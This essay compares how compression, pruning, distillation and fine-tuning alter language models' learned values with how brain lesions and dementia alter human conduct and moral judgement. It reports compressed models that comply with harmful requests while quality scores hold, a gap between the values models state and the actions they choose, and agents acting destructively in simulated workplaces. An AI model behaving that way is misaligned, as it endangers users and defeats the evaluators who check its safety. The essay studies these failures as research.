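# Whether learned values survive damage, compression and degradation of the underlying network

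## What is a learned value, and what does it mean for one to survive damage?

Brain damage can change what a person cares about while leaving intelligence and memory close to normal. Large language models, the AI systems that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, can change in a similar-looking way when engineers compress them to run on cheaper hardware. The compressed copy can score about as well as the original on ordinary tests but comply with harmful requests that the original declined.

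The classic human example is the patient E.V.R., whom de Oliveira-Souza, Paranhos and colleagues (2019) describe in *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy*. After surgeons removed a tumour from the front of his brain, he still performed normally on cognitive tests, but he lost his social judgement, he went bankrupt, and his wife and friends abandoned him. A very high IQ does not prevent such losses. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested six people with injuries to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. One of them had an IQ of 143, but a neuropsychologist using interviews and family reports gave that patient the worst possible ratings for empathy, embarrassment and guilt.

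*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared compressed copies of six small models with their originals. In one copy of Meta's Llama 3.2, the main score for text quality did not change, but the share of harmful requests the model refused fell by about 21 percentage points, so someone checking only the quality score would have missed the drop.

### What counts as a value

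A value is a stable disposition to treat some outcomes or acts as better than others, and it shows in judgement and conduct. A disposition concerns what someone would do, so an honest person is still honest while asleep. One act is therefore weak evidence of a value. Good evidence covers many situations, including some in which acting on the value means giving something up. A learned value is one that a person or model acquired through upbringing or training. E.V.R. had behaved acceptably for most of his life, unlike people with lifelong psychopathy, so he had learned values that he could lose.

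This definition leaves open whether a language model feels or believes anything. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach in *Values in the Wild*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models. They defined a value as any normative consideration that appeared to influence an answer to a subjective question. They judged this from the answers and made no claim about the model's inner nature.

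Tests of learned values can measure value knowledge, judgement or conduct. Value knowledge is the ability to state a norm or say what would be right. Judgement is the verdict on a particular case, often one in which norms conflict. Conduct is what a person or model does when facing a choice.

Earlier work had found that people with vmPFC damage still know explicit social and moral rules. Koenigs and colleagues gave six such patients a set of dilemmas, and all six rejected the acts that nearly everybody rejects, such as abandoning a baby to escape the burden of caring for it. They differed from the comparison groups only on harder cases, such as smothering a baby to save a number of people, where they endorsed the harmful act more often. An examiner who asked only about rules or only about easy cases would have found nothing wrong.

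Laboratory tasks can miss the problem too. In *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) let people choose, for each picture, whether to attend to a refugee child's feelings or describe the child's appearance. The 13 patients with vmPFC damage chose feelings 47% of the time, compared with 37% for healthy participants, although people with this injury have well-documented trouble with empathy in daily life. With groups this small, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but the figures give no sign that patients avoid empathy when offered the choice on a screen.

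Even undamaged language models show a gap between the values they endorse and the actions they choose. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) calls this the value-action gap. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) had ten models fill in a standard values questionnaire and then choose actions in 3,000 situations drawn from requests for advice on Reddit. The two resulting value profiles correlated at only 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 human participants, though neither correlation is precise because each profile contains just ten numbers. The models were much better at recognizing which actions express which values. When told simply to find the action that best expressed a named value, four of them chose correctly about 89% of the time.

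Choosing an action from a list is different from carrying it out. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates whether an act is right, whether people would report it, and "Do you report?", but a model's answer to the last question is only a stated intention. Its conduct can be observed when it works as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself, and there the gap between judgement and conduct is wider. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models that do well on tests of judgement can act destructively in simulated workplaces when goals conflict or others pressure them.

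A modified model has value integrity if it still has the values that testers found in the original. Being able to recite the norm isn't enough, though its answers don't have to match the original's word for word. A fair test compares the modified model with the original on the same kind of task, because any gap between the model's stated values and its behavior may have existed before the modification.

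Most studies of compressed models test something much narrower. They measure the refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and social bias, the tendency to fall back on stereotypes. Kadadekar also tested truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model out of refusing. By contrast, Huang, Durmus and colleagues catalogued 3,307 distinct values in about 308,000 conversations, including transparency, historical accuracy and, in advice about relationships, healthy boundaries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the labelling and had also produced most of the conversations, so a different labeller might well have arrived at a different total. Still, Claude strongly resisted the user in only 3% of those conversations, which means refusal tests examine a rare, though important, situation.

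A falling refusal rate is also ambiguous. The model may have lost the value behind its refusals, or it may no longer understand that the request is harmful. Asking it separately whether the request is dangerous would help distinguish the two.

### Where a model's values come from

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. It does this through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. Most current models have billions of them, and training consists of adjusting them. Any disposition a model has towards honesty or refusal is stored in the same weights as its grammar and arithmetic, so changing the weights to save memory can also change that disposition.

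Training has two stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more probable. This produces a system that can continue a sermon or a threat with equal fluency. Post-training is much shorter and turns this system into an assistant. Developers train values in during this second stage, usually by several methods at once. They give the model example answers to imitate. They have a person or another model pick the better of two answers, then adjust the weights to favour the preferred kind. They also write down principles and train the model to answer in accordance with them, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI.

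*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 models, some only pretrained and some also post-trained. Pretraining alone had produced internal patterns that separate care, fairness, loyalty and similar concerns roughly as people do, and post-training then changed some of those patterns. The study did not damage the models, so it does not test whether damage might impair a model's disposition to act on values while sparing its knowledge of them. That could happen if the knowledge comes mostly from the long pretraining stage and the disposition mostly from the short post-training stage, and it would match the pattern seen in the patients.

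### Four ways to alter a finished model

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, which limits it to a few allowed values. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at 4 bits. A quantized copy is often the only one that will run on a laptop or phone. Volunteers and companies publish many of these copies. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) mentions hundreds for a single model from the Qwen family.

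Pruning means setting some weights to zero or removing whole parts of the network, such as layers. The aim is again to save memory and computation, on the theory that much of a large network is unnecessary.

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student costs less to run and often performs better than if it had learned from raw text alone.

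Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on clinical notes, or a company might use its support conversations, because this is far cheaper than training a new model from scratch.

"Damage" describes quantization and pruning better than it describes distillation or fine-tuning. Quantization and pruning disturb a network without teaching it anything, much as an injury does, and any change in values is a side effect. A distilled student is a different network that never had the teacher's weights, so the question is whether it inherits the teacher's values. Fine-tuning is more like new experience, and the new data may carry values of their own.

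### Fading, breaking and changing direction

Suppose a model faces 100 choices between an honest answer and a deceptive one, and the undamaged model picks honesty 90 times. A model with no preference would pick honesty about 50 times. The invented figures below show three possible effects of increasing damage on the number of honest choices.

| Pattern | No damage | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
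| Fading | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Breaking | 90 | 89 | 88 | 52 | 50 |
| Changing direction | 90 | 75 | 55 | 35 | 20 |

Values fade when they lose function in rough proportion to the damage, which engineers call graceful degradation. They break when degradation is abrupt, with little loss up to some amount of damage and then a large loss over a small further amount. The difference matters to anyone who tests a model at one level of compression and releases it at another, because a good result at 20% compression is a fair guide to 25% if values fade, but may be no guide if they break.

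A change of direction is different from fading. At the right-hand end of the table, the faded model is indifferent between honesty and deception, while the model that has changed direction picks deception four times out of five. Brain injury can have a milder version of this effect, with damage in different places pushing judgement in opposite directions. People with vmPFC damage become more likely to approve of harming one person to save several, but McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure essential to memory, approved of it less often than healthy people did. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes from earlier work that compression can also weaken or strengthen a model's tendency to refuse. A stronger tendency isn't always better, since the model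 may start to refuse harmless questions.

Refusal rates are a poor way to detect a reversal in a model's values, because a model that refuses nothing might be indifferent to harm or might actively favour it.

Whether a loss looks gradual or sudden also depends on what the tester records. A model's decision margin is how much higher it scores its chosen answer than the runner-up. Damage could shrink that margin from 0.40 to 0.02 without changing the answer, but a small further disturbance would then change it. If many test items had similar margins, a tester who recorded only the answers would see a sudden loss even though the margins had shrunk steadily.

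### Flips, net shift and perplexity

Neurologists call it a dissociation when damage impairs one ability and spares another. E.V.R. showed one between cognition and conduct, and the compressed Llama model showed one between text quality and refusal. But general damage can look the same if one test is more sensitive than the other.

Averages can hide changes as well. A flip is a change in the answer to one test item between the original model and the modified one. Net shift is the change in the overall rate once flips in opposite directions have cancelled. Say the original refuses 180 of 200 harmful requests. The compressed copy answers 25 of those 180, but it refuses 15 that the original answered. That makes 40 flips and a net shift of only 10 requests, or 5 percentage points. Nikolić and colleagues put the relation into a formula for test scores, which carries over to refusals:

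new rate = old rate + flips × (2*f* − 1) / *N*

Here *N* is the number of items and *f* is the share of flips that raise the rate. In the example, *f* is 15/40, so the rate changes by 40 × (−0.25) / 200 = −0.05. When *f* is one half, the rate does not change, however many answers flip.

A compressed model can keep nearly the same accuracy while changing many of its answers. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tried six quantization schemes on seven standard tests. Accuracy changed by at most 2%, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. Models' wrong answers have a smaller margin over the next option than their right ones, so compression changes a larger share of the wrong answers. A fair number of those become correct, which offsets the right answers that become wrong. The changes may not balance out on a safety test, because if the original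 model refuses nearly everything it should, it has few failures for compression to correct.

Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, has the same weakness. It is *e* raised to the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. If the original model gives two correct tokens probabilities of 0.4 and 0.4, and a compressed copy gives them 0.2 and 0.8, both models have a perplexity of 2.5, even though the copy has changed its prediction for each token. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, so it is often the only check that people run after compression. They commonly run it on encyclopedia articles, which rarely give a model reason to refuse anything or to choose between honesty and deception.

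## What happens to a person's values when one part of the brain is destroyed?

A stroke, wound or operation can destroy one part of the brain and leave the rest working. Neurologists call the damaged area a lesion. If a lesion changes a person's conduct but not their memory or reasoning, the conduct must have depended on something that memory and reasoning don't require. The evidence comes from only a small number of people.

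### Phineas Gage and E.V.R.

In 1848, an explosion on a New England railway line drove an iron bar through the head of Phineas Gage, a 25-year-old foreman. The bar entered his left cheek and came out of the top of his skull, but he survived. Loring and Meador quote a local newspaper that described him that afternoon as "in full possession of his reason". *The neurobiology of moral sense* (Marazziti, Baroni and colleagues, 2013) retells the traditional story, in which a serious and efficient worker became a foul-mouthed man who dropped every plan he made, and his old employers refused to take him back. His sense of what things were worth may also have changed. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) quotes an early description in which Gage would not take $1,000 for a few pebbles from a river bed, though his memory was as good as ever.

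It is unclear how long the change in Gage lasted. The good descriptions date from soon after the accident, and nobody examined him scientifically in later life. Macmillan and Lena argued in 2010 that storytellers had exaggerated much of what happened to him afterwards. He also developed epilepsy many years later, which could itself have affected his behaviour. His case is decent evidence that an injury to the front of the brain can change conduct, but it does little to show that the change is permanent.

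The case of E.V.R. is far better documented. He was head of accounts at a home-building firm, and Schneider and Koenigs (2017) describe him as prudent and responsible both at work and at home. When he was 35, surgeons removed a meningioma, a tumour that grows from the membranes around the brain, and the operation left him with a lesion in the vmPFC on both sides. When Eslinger and Damasio published his case in 1985, his behaviour had been abnormal for eight years without getting better or worse. He scored in the superior range on intelligence tests, neurological examinations found nothing else wrong, and scans showed no damage outside the vmPFC. Because he seemed so able but could not meet his obligations, people thought he was faking an illness.

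According to the original report, which Messimeris and colleagues quote, he went bankrupt after ignoring warnings from family and friends and putting all his savings into a building partnership with a former coworker whom the firm had fired. He also struggled with small decisions. He could spend hours deciding where to have dinner, comparing menus and seating plans and driving to each restaurant to see how busy it was, and still fail to choose.

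In 1991 Saver and Damasio tested what E.V.R. still understood about social life. He could think of ways to handle a social problem, predict how they would turn out and reason through a moral dilemma at least as well as healthy people. By these measures, his knowledge of values had survived even though his conduct had deteriorated.

Damasio and his colleagues explained the gap with what they called somatic markers. They proposed that in a healthy person, a situation that once led to punishment or reward brings back some of the bodily feeling that went with it, and this feeling marks an option as bad or good before deliberation starts. On their account, a patient with vmPFC damage can still list the options and their consequences, but none of them feels worse than another. Koenigs and colleagues tested six vmPFC patients, and all six had abnormally weak sweating responses to emotionally charged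 pictures, which fits this idea. The 1991 tests cannot rule out a more mundane explanation, which is that laboratory problems come already spelled out, with nothing at stake, whereas in daily life E.V.R. had to notice the problem himself and then commit to an answer.

Ventromedial damage also impairs some social knowledge. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) compared 20 patients with ventromedial lesions, 9 with damage on the outer side of the frontal lobes, and 23 healthy volunteers. Only the ventromedial group did worse than the volunteers at reading nonverbal expressions of emotion. So a patient who can still say that it is wrong to humiliate a friend may not notice when a friend feels humiliated.

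The hours E.V.R. spent choosing restaurants raise a different possibility, that he had lost something more general than moral values. Messimeris and colleagues reviewed group studies of choices about food, money and other goods. People with vmPFC damage choose less consistently when they face the same options again, but their preferences still tend to be transitive: if they prefer A to B and B to C, they generally prefer A to C. They also have trouble revising a value when circumstances change. In one kind of experiment, they kept choosing pictures that represented a food they had just eaten their fill of. The effects on consistency are small and some studies did not find them, so they can hardly explain E.V.R.'s ruined life by themselves. But they suggest that the damage makes preferences less stable, and stability is part of what makes a disposition a value.

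### Injuries in early childhood

E.V.R. had 35 years to learn how to behave before his brain was damaged. In 1999, Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage at 3 months and 15 months of age. Like him, they behaved badly, but they also did badly on tests of social and moral reasoning. Taber-Thomas and colleagues followed this up in 2014 with simple moral scenarios. They found that people with vmPFC damage from childhood were unusually willing to endorse breaking a moral rule for their own benefit, while people who suffered the same damage as adults were not. Williams, Wood and colleagues (2020), in *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability*, discuss both studies as evidence that an early injury can interrupt moral development.

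*Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) describes a boy, B.W., whose left vmPFC formed abnormally before birth. He had average or better intelligence, caring parents and well-behaved siblings. But he stole and lied without remorse, set fires at home and in the family's church, and hit his father on the head with a wrench the day after his father restrained him. His parents also completed a questionnaire that measures callousness and lack of emotion. Based on their answers, B.W. scored 9, while each of the three siblings they rated scored 1.

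Boes and colleagues point out that B.W.'s case is informative because he could have no memories of living with a working vmPFC. Someone whose vmPFC is damaged in adulthood may still draw on decades of such memories, stored elsewhere in the brain. But B.W.'s brain abnormalities were more extensive than the first scans suggested. He also had epilepsy, and when surgeons later operated on him, they found abnormal cells in the left amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that is important for emotion. Damage to the vmPFC may therefore not explain all of his problems.

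An injury in middle childhood can have an intermediate result. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* (Bahia, Takada and colleagues, 2013) describes a man who, at nine, jammed an iron bar into running sawmill machinery. The bar spun back and fractured his skull. He grew up impulsive and quarrelsome, and as an adult he punched his teenage son in front of the boy's friends for little reason. Yet he felt guilty about what he did and partly understood that something was wrong with him. Bahia and colleagues suggest this was because he had already learned most social rules by the time of the injury. They also note that the damage was lighter on the left side, which might also explain his guilt and partial insight.

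The simplest reading of the contrast is that a person needs the vmPFC to acquire certain values and to act on them, but not to keep the knowledge of them. A child who doesn't feel much when another child cries or a parent is angry has little to learn from, while an adult who loses those feelings has already learned the values and can still state them.

That reading goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Very few people have had early damage confined to this region, and their injuries differ in cause and extent. Early damage can also affect a child's upbringing. A difficult child may lose friends and schooling, and with them many chances to learn how to treat people. Some of what looks like a direct effect of the brain damage could therefore come from a lack of practice.

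### What moral dilemmas reveal

Koenigs and colleagues compared their six patients, all injured as adults, with 12 people who had brain damage elsewhere and 12 who had none. Everyone read 50 short scenarios, each ending with a question of the form "Would you ... in order to ...?" Eighteen had no moral content. Eleven were "impersonal" moral dilemmas, such as turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The other 21 were "personal" moral dilemmas, the best known of which is pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

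The groups differed reliably only on the harder personal dilemmas, the 13 on which the comparison subjects had disagreed. On these, the odds that a patient would endorse the harmful act were 4.7 times those of a healthy person and 5.4 times those of a person with other brain damage. If a healthy person had a 20% chance of endorsing an act, a patient's chance would be about 54%. These figures are imprecise because there were only six patients, and the comparison with healthy people only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the difference was in the same direction in all 13 dilemmas, and other research groups have since found the same pattern in other vmPFC patients.

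Koenigs and colleagues called these answers "utilitarian", after the moral theory on which the right act is the one that produces the most good, counting everyone equally, but they did not claim that the patients had adopted the theory. On their account, a healthy person who imagines pushing a man off a bridge feels an aversion that competes with the aim of saving more lives. The patients lack this aversion and fall back on explicit rules, one of which favours saving more people. The account also explains why all six patients rejected the harmful act in the easy cases, where no rule favoured it.

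Critics object to the label because an answer can agree with utilitarianism without coming from concern for the general good. In a brain-imaging study of healthy people, *Cold or calculating?* found that those who gave such answers tended either to like effortful thinking or to score high on psychoticism, a trait associated with low empathy. The answers were associated with reduced activity in a region linked to guilt and concern for others only in the second group. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* likewise distinguishes two routes to the same verdict, stronger reasoning and weaker emotion. The patients fit the second route better. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* (Heinzelmann, Ugazio and Tobler, 2012) describes an experiment in which vmPFC patients did not show the skin response that healthy people have before they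 endorse a harm.

The patients' behaviour in the ultimatum game is another reason to doubt that they care more about total welfare. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Someone who wanted the largest total benefit would accept even a low offer, but vmPFC patients reject unfair offers more often than other people do. Koenigs and colleagues attribute this to poorly controlled anger when the patients themselves are treated badly.

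"Reduced aversion to harming" therefore describes the finding better than "utilitarian". The patients still minded about harm to some degree, since they rejected hurting people for selfish reasons. The experiment didn't measure conduct, because none of the patients had to act.

### A change that reversed

In 2003 Burns and Swerdlow described a man who became sexually interested in children while a tumour was growing in his right orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe just above the eye socket. Surgeons removed the tumour and his conduct returned to normal. When the behaviour later came back, the tumour had regrown.

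With most patients, doctors can compare only one "before" with one "after", so the person may have been changing anyway, or earlier signs may have gone unnoticed. This man's conduct changed three times, each time following the state of the tumour, which makes coincidence much less plausible. His recovery also suggests that the tumour had disrupted his old restraint without erasing it. Removing a tumour relieves pressure on the surrounding tissue, but a patient does not learn how to behave from the operation, so whatever had kept his conduct in check before the illness must have been largely still there. E.V.R., who had lost the tissue itself, did not recover.

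The tumour might have created a new desire, or it might have weakened the man's control over one he already had. These would be very different changes to his values, but the sequence of events would look the same either way. The location of the affected tissue is also uncertain, because a tumour can press on tissue some distance away. *Idiopathic and acquired pedophilia as two distinct disorders* brought together this and other cases in which the behaviour began after brain damage or disease, and the lesions were in very different places. A single case also cannot show how often such a tumour has this effect, and most people who have one may never come to a psychiatrist's attention.

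### Many lesions, perhaps one network

If lesions in different places can have similar effects on conduct, they may be interrupting the same network. Darby, Horn and colleagues tested this idea on published cases in *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior* (2017). They found 17 patients in whom the timing of the criminal behavior suggested that the lesion had caused it. Fifteen had no criminal record before the lesion, and two stopped offending after treatment. Twelve of the 17 had committed violent crimes. At least seven of the lesions did not extend into the vmPFC or the orbitofrontal cortex.

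In lesion network mapping, researchers first trace each lesion onto a standard map of the brain. They then use resting scans of healthy people, 1,000 in this study, to find regions whose activity rises and falls with activity at the lesion site. Finally, they overlay the resulting maps to find the regions that appear for every patient. All 17 lesions were connected in this sense to the lower orbitofrontal cortex and the front of the temporal lobes, and 16 were connected to the vmPFC. A second set of 23 offenders, in whom the timing was less clear, gave nearly the same map. The lesion sites were also connected to regions that are active when healthy people make moral decisions, weigh up rewards or work out what others are thinking. They were not connected to regions associated with empathy, which suggests that lost empathy is not the whole explanation.

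Darby and colleagues inferred the network from healthy brains rather than scanning or testing the patients themselves, and that inference is now in dispute. Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, re-examined data from many such studies and found very similar networks for conditions as different as addiction and epilepsy. They explain the similarity mathematically. Every study takes its connections from the same kind of reference map, so combining enough lesions brings the result closer to a general pattern of that map, whatever the disease.

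Defenders of the method reply that careful studies compare their lesions with lesions that cause other symptoms, which should cancel out anything common to all of them. Darby and colleagues compared the offenders' lesions with 63 lesions from four other syndromes and found that the offenders' lesions had significantly stronger connections to moral regions. Van den Heuvel does not accept that such comparisons solve the problem. Askham (2026), in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, quotes a neuroscientist from neither camp who thinks the truth is somewhere between the two positions, and mentions a 2020 study in which the method could not predict the problems people had after a stroke.

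Later work on acquired crime has not settled the matter, partly because researchers keep reusing the same few patients. *The origins of evil* reanalysed the 17 lesions with a different technique, based on brain activity during tasks, and found only weak overlap between the patients' networks. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression finds two distinct network injury patterns* (Miller, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined 61 people who had become aggressive or irritable after a lesion. They fell into two groups. The larger group had lesions connected to the vmPFC, and 25 of its 47 members had reportedly committed crimes. But 29 of the 61 people had also been in the earlier study of crime.

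Kelley (2025), in *Study finds link between brain injury and criminal behavior*, describes a comparison of 17 people who began offending after a brain injury with 706 patients who had other symptoms. The offenders' lesions most often affected the right uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that joins the amygdala to the orbitofrontal cortex. Damage anywhere along this bundle could have a similar effect to damage at either end. Although the exact network is uncertain, a person's conduct can change for the worse even when the vmPFC is undamaged.

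### The patients whom nobody writes about

All these cases have the same weakness: doctors published them because something striking had happened. Experts responding to Darby's study through the Science Media Centre pointed out that many people with similar lesions probably show no criminal behaviour, and nobody wrote up their cases. If 140 of 1,000 people with frontal injuries became violent, and journals published ten of those 140 cases and none of the other 860, a reader would see ten injured patients, all of them violent.

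The invented figure of 140 is close to a real one. Darby and colleagues cite studies in which violence or crime occurred in about 9% of people with traumatic brain injuries and 14% of those with frontal lobe injuries. The share is far higher in behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD), a disease that spreads through these regions. Most people with a frontal injury do not become violent, and some of those who do might have done so anyway. Crime is a crude measure of changed values, however. A bad investment and an inability to manage his life ruined E.V.R., and neither would appear in a count of violent offences.

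Few cases have been published even of acquired sociopathy, a broader change in character in which a previously normal person develops a lasting disregard for other people's rights. De Oliveira-Souza and colleagues searched the literature up to 2018 and found only 85 cases. They also cite patients who had lost large parts of both frontal lobes without becoming sociopathic. The side of the injury may partly explain why outcomes differ. In four closely matched patients studied by Tranel and colleagues, vmPFC damage on the right changed the personality of a man but not of a woman, and damage on the left did the reverse. Four people are too few to establish a rule. Genes, upbringing and support after the injury probably matter too.

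A few patients changed for the better, which De Oliveira-Souza and colleagues, citing several reports, call a "paradoxically beneficial effect". These reports have their own selection problem, and "better" may mean only that a patient became calmer and easier to live with. But they count against the idea that one part of the brain holds a store of good conduct that injury can only deplete. Dispositions such as irritability and anxiety also depend on the brain, and a lesion can weaken them too.

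To learn how often each outcome occurs, researchers would have to enrol people soon after an injury, before anyone knew how they would behave, and follow all of them. Darby and colleagues called for such studies. Without them, the famous cases show how damage to one part of the brain can affect a person's values, but are little guide to its usual effect.

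## What happens to values when brain disease spreads slowly?

A stroke or an operation damages the brain once, while the diseases that cause dementia kill brain cells for years, usually starting in one area and spreading to others. Clinics see hundreds of dementia patients and keep records on all of them, whether or not they have done anything shocking. Researchers can therefore estimate how often conduct changes, which they cannot do from published lesion cases.

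### Two diseases that start in different places

Alzheimer's disease, the most common cause of dementia, begins in the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, deep in the temporal lobes. It later spreads to regions towards the back of the brain. Memory for recent events usually fails first.

Behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD) begins in the vmPFC and orbitofrontal cortex, the front of the temporal lobes, and the anterior insula, a fold of cortex that helps sense the body's state. The back of the brain stays fairly healthy at first. Families notice changes in personality, manners and sympathy, but the patient may still do quite well on ordinary cognitive tests. In *Neural substrates of socioemotional self-awareness in neurodegenerative disease*, 28 people with bvFTD averaged 25.9 out of 30 on a short test of general cognition, while 23 people with Alzheimer's disease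 averaged 19.9.

This difference in starting point explains how memory can fail while values hold. Someone with early Alzheimer's disease may forget a quarrel within the hour but still feel bad about hurting a friend, because that feeling depends largely on the vmPFC, insula and amygdala, which are still fairly intact. In bvFTD the damage starts in and around those regions, so a patient may remember the quarrel clearly but not care about having hurt the friend.

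BvFTD damages values before memory, and Alzheimer's disease does the reverse. Neurologists call such a pair of opposite patterns a double dissociation, and it is much better evidence for separate systems than a dissociation in one direction. The bvFTD pattern alone could mean that values are more fragile than memory and that any brain disease would damage them first, but the Alzheimer's pattern makes that unlikely.

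### Moral judgement in 17 studies

*Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* (Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 17 studies published up to January 2025. Twelve included people with bvFTD and seven included people with Alzheimer's disease. Most of the studies used moral dilemmas such as the runaway trolley, or asked people to judge intended and accidental harms. Others asked about moral emotions or had people explain their reasoning. The reviewers rated 11 of the studies as strong, but even the largest had only 37 people with bvFTD. They excluded studies only of cheating or dishonesty, so the review is mainly about judgement rather than conduct.

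Their main conclusion is that people with bvFTD are unusually willing to endorse harming one person to save several, and react to the harm with less emotion. People with Alzheimer's disease usually keep their aversion to harming others. In one of the studies, Fong and colleagues compared 10 people with bvFTD, 11 with Alzheimer's disease and 13 healthy volunteers. The bvFTD group was more willing to do harm in a personal dilemma but not in an impersonal one. The personal dilemma raised bodily arousal less in the bvFTD group than in the other two. Another study, with 26 people in each group, found that patients with either disease still knew moral norms, much as people with vmPFC lesions do.

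The review describes the bias towards harmful choices in bvFTD as consistent, but some of the studies it covers don't show this bias. Strikwerda-Brown and colleagues found that 26 people with bvFTD made much the same choices as everyone else, but 61.5% of them afterwards reported feeling "extremely good" about decisions that healthy people find painful. The loss of normal moral feeling is therefore better established than any change in choices.

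Alzheimer's disease also affects moral judgement. In one study, 25 patients did worse than healthy people in an interview about moral problems. Their scores were related to their abstract and visuospatial reasoning but not to behavioural symptoms, so they may have had trouble following the problems. The disease may also partly explain their aversion to harm, since hippocampal damage alone seems to strengthen that aversion.

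### Criminal behaviour

Liljegren, Naasan and colleagues (2015) provide the most detailed evidence on conduct in *Criminal Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*. They searched the medical records of 2,397 patients at a memory clinic in San Francisco for words such as "arrest", "shoplifting" and "trespass", then read the notes that contained them. They counted only behaviour that had emerged during the illness. The table shows the share of patients with such behaviour in three diagnostic groups. The semantic variant is a related disease that begins in the front of the temporal lobes and mainly affects language.

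| | bvFTD | Semantic variant | Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 171 | 89 | 545 |
| Any criminal behaviour | 37.4% | 27.0% | 7.7% |
| Criminal behaviour as first symptom | 14.0% | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| Theft | 14.6% | 12.4% | 0.7% |
| Violence towards people | 6.4% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

The study's definition of "criminal" included breaches of social decorum that could lead to legal trouble, and half of the violence in bvFTD was verbal. The researchers had no access to criminal records, and some families probably did not report embarrassing incidents. These problems make the absolute rates unreliable, but they are less likely to explain a fivefold difference between two groups at the same clinic.

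The same offence can also have very different causes. An 83-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease took a pie from a grocery shop without paying. She had returned a pie there earlier, and the staff had told her she could exchange it another day. A 59-year-old woman with bvFTD went every day to a private property she liked, even after she was told she would be prosecuted. She also enjoyed emptying bags of rubbish from a moving car. The first woman seems to have been confused about what she owed, while the second knew the relevant facts and ignored them. Liljegren and colleagues note that people with bvFTD understand their actions and can sometimes say that those actions were wrong.

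Repetition helps to distinguish a changed disposition from a single mistake. In *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, Liljegren, Landqvist Waldö and colleagues (2019) studied Swedish patients whose diagnoses pathologists had confirmed after death. According to *Neurodegenerative Disorders in Criminal Offending and Cognitive Decline Among Aging Inmates*, criminal behaviour occurred in 42% of those with frontotemporal dementia and 14.9% of those with Alzheimer's disease. It recurred in 82% of those cases in the frontotemporal group and 53.3% in the Alzheimer's group.

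The location of the damage may matter more than which disease causes it. In the San Francisco study, pathologists examined the brains of 31 patients who had died. One man diagnosed with bvFTD turned out to have had Alzheimer's disease, yet he had stolen, made sexual advances and been violent, which is more common in people with bvFTD.

*Criminal minds in dementia* (Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo, 2025) combined 14 studies of such behaviour. The average rate was about 53% in bvFTD and 12% in Alzheimer's disease, and the odds were about eight times as high in bvFTD. The analysis covered 236,360 people, but only 339 had bvFTD. About half of those 339 came from the San Francisco clinic, so the analysis is less independent of the earlier study than its size suggests.

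### Is the patient still the same person?

Relatives see far more of a patient's conduct than the small part that involves the police. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) asked relatives how the patient had changed. They recruited 248 people through online support groups. Of these, 76 described someone with frontotemporal dementia, 114 someone with Alzheimer's disease, and 58 someone with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly destroys control of movement. Most were the patient's spouse or partner and saw the patient every day.

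The relatives rated how much the patient had changed on a long list of traits, and the researchers used the 15 most closely related to morality, such as honesty and compassion, and the 15 least related, such as curiosity and humour. The relatives also rated symptoms such as memory loss and answered four questions about identity, including how far the patient was "still the same person underneath", from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The average answer to that question was 4.22 for ALS, 3.37 for Alzheimer's disease and 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia. The three illnesses had interfered with daily life to about the same degree, so general severity does not explain the difference.

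A statistical model then estimated the effect of each kind of change while holding the others constant. Moral change had a standardized effect of 0.73, meaning that each additional standard deviation of moral change predicted a perceived change in identity 0.73 standard deviations larger. Language problems had a small effect of 0.15, and memory loss had no measurable effect.

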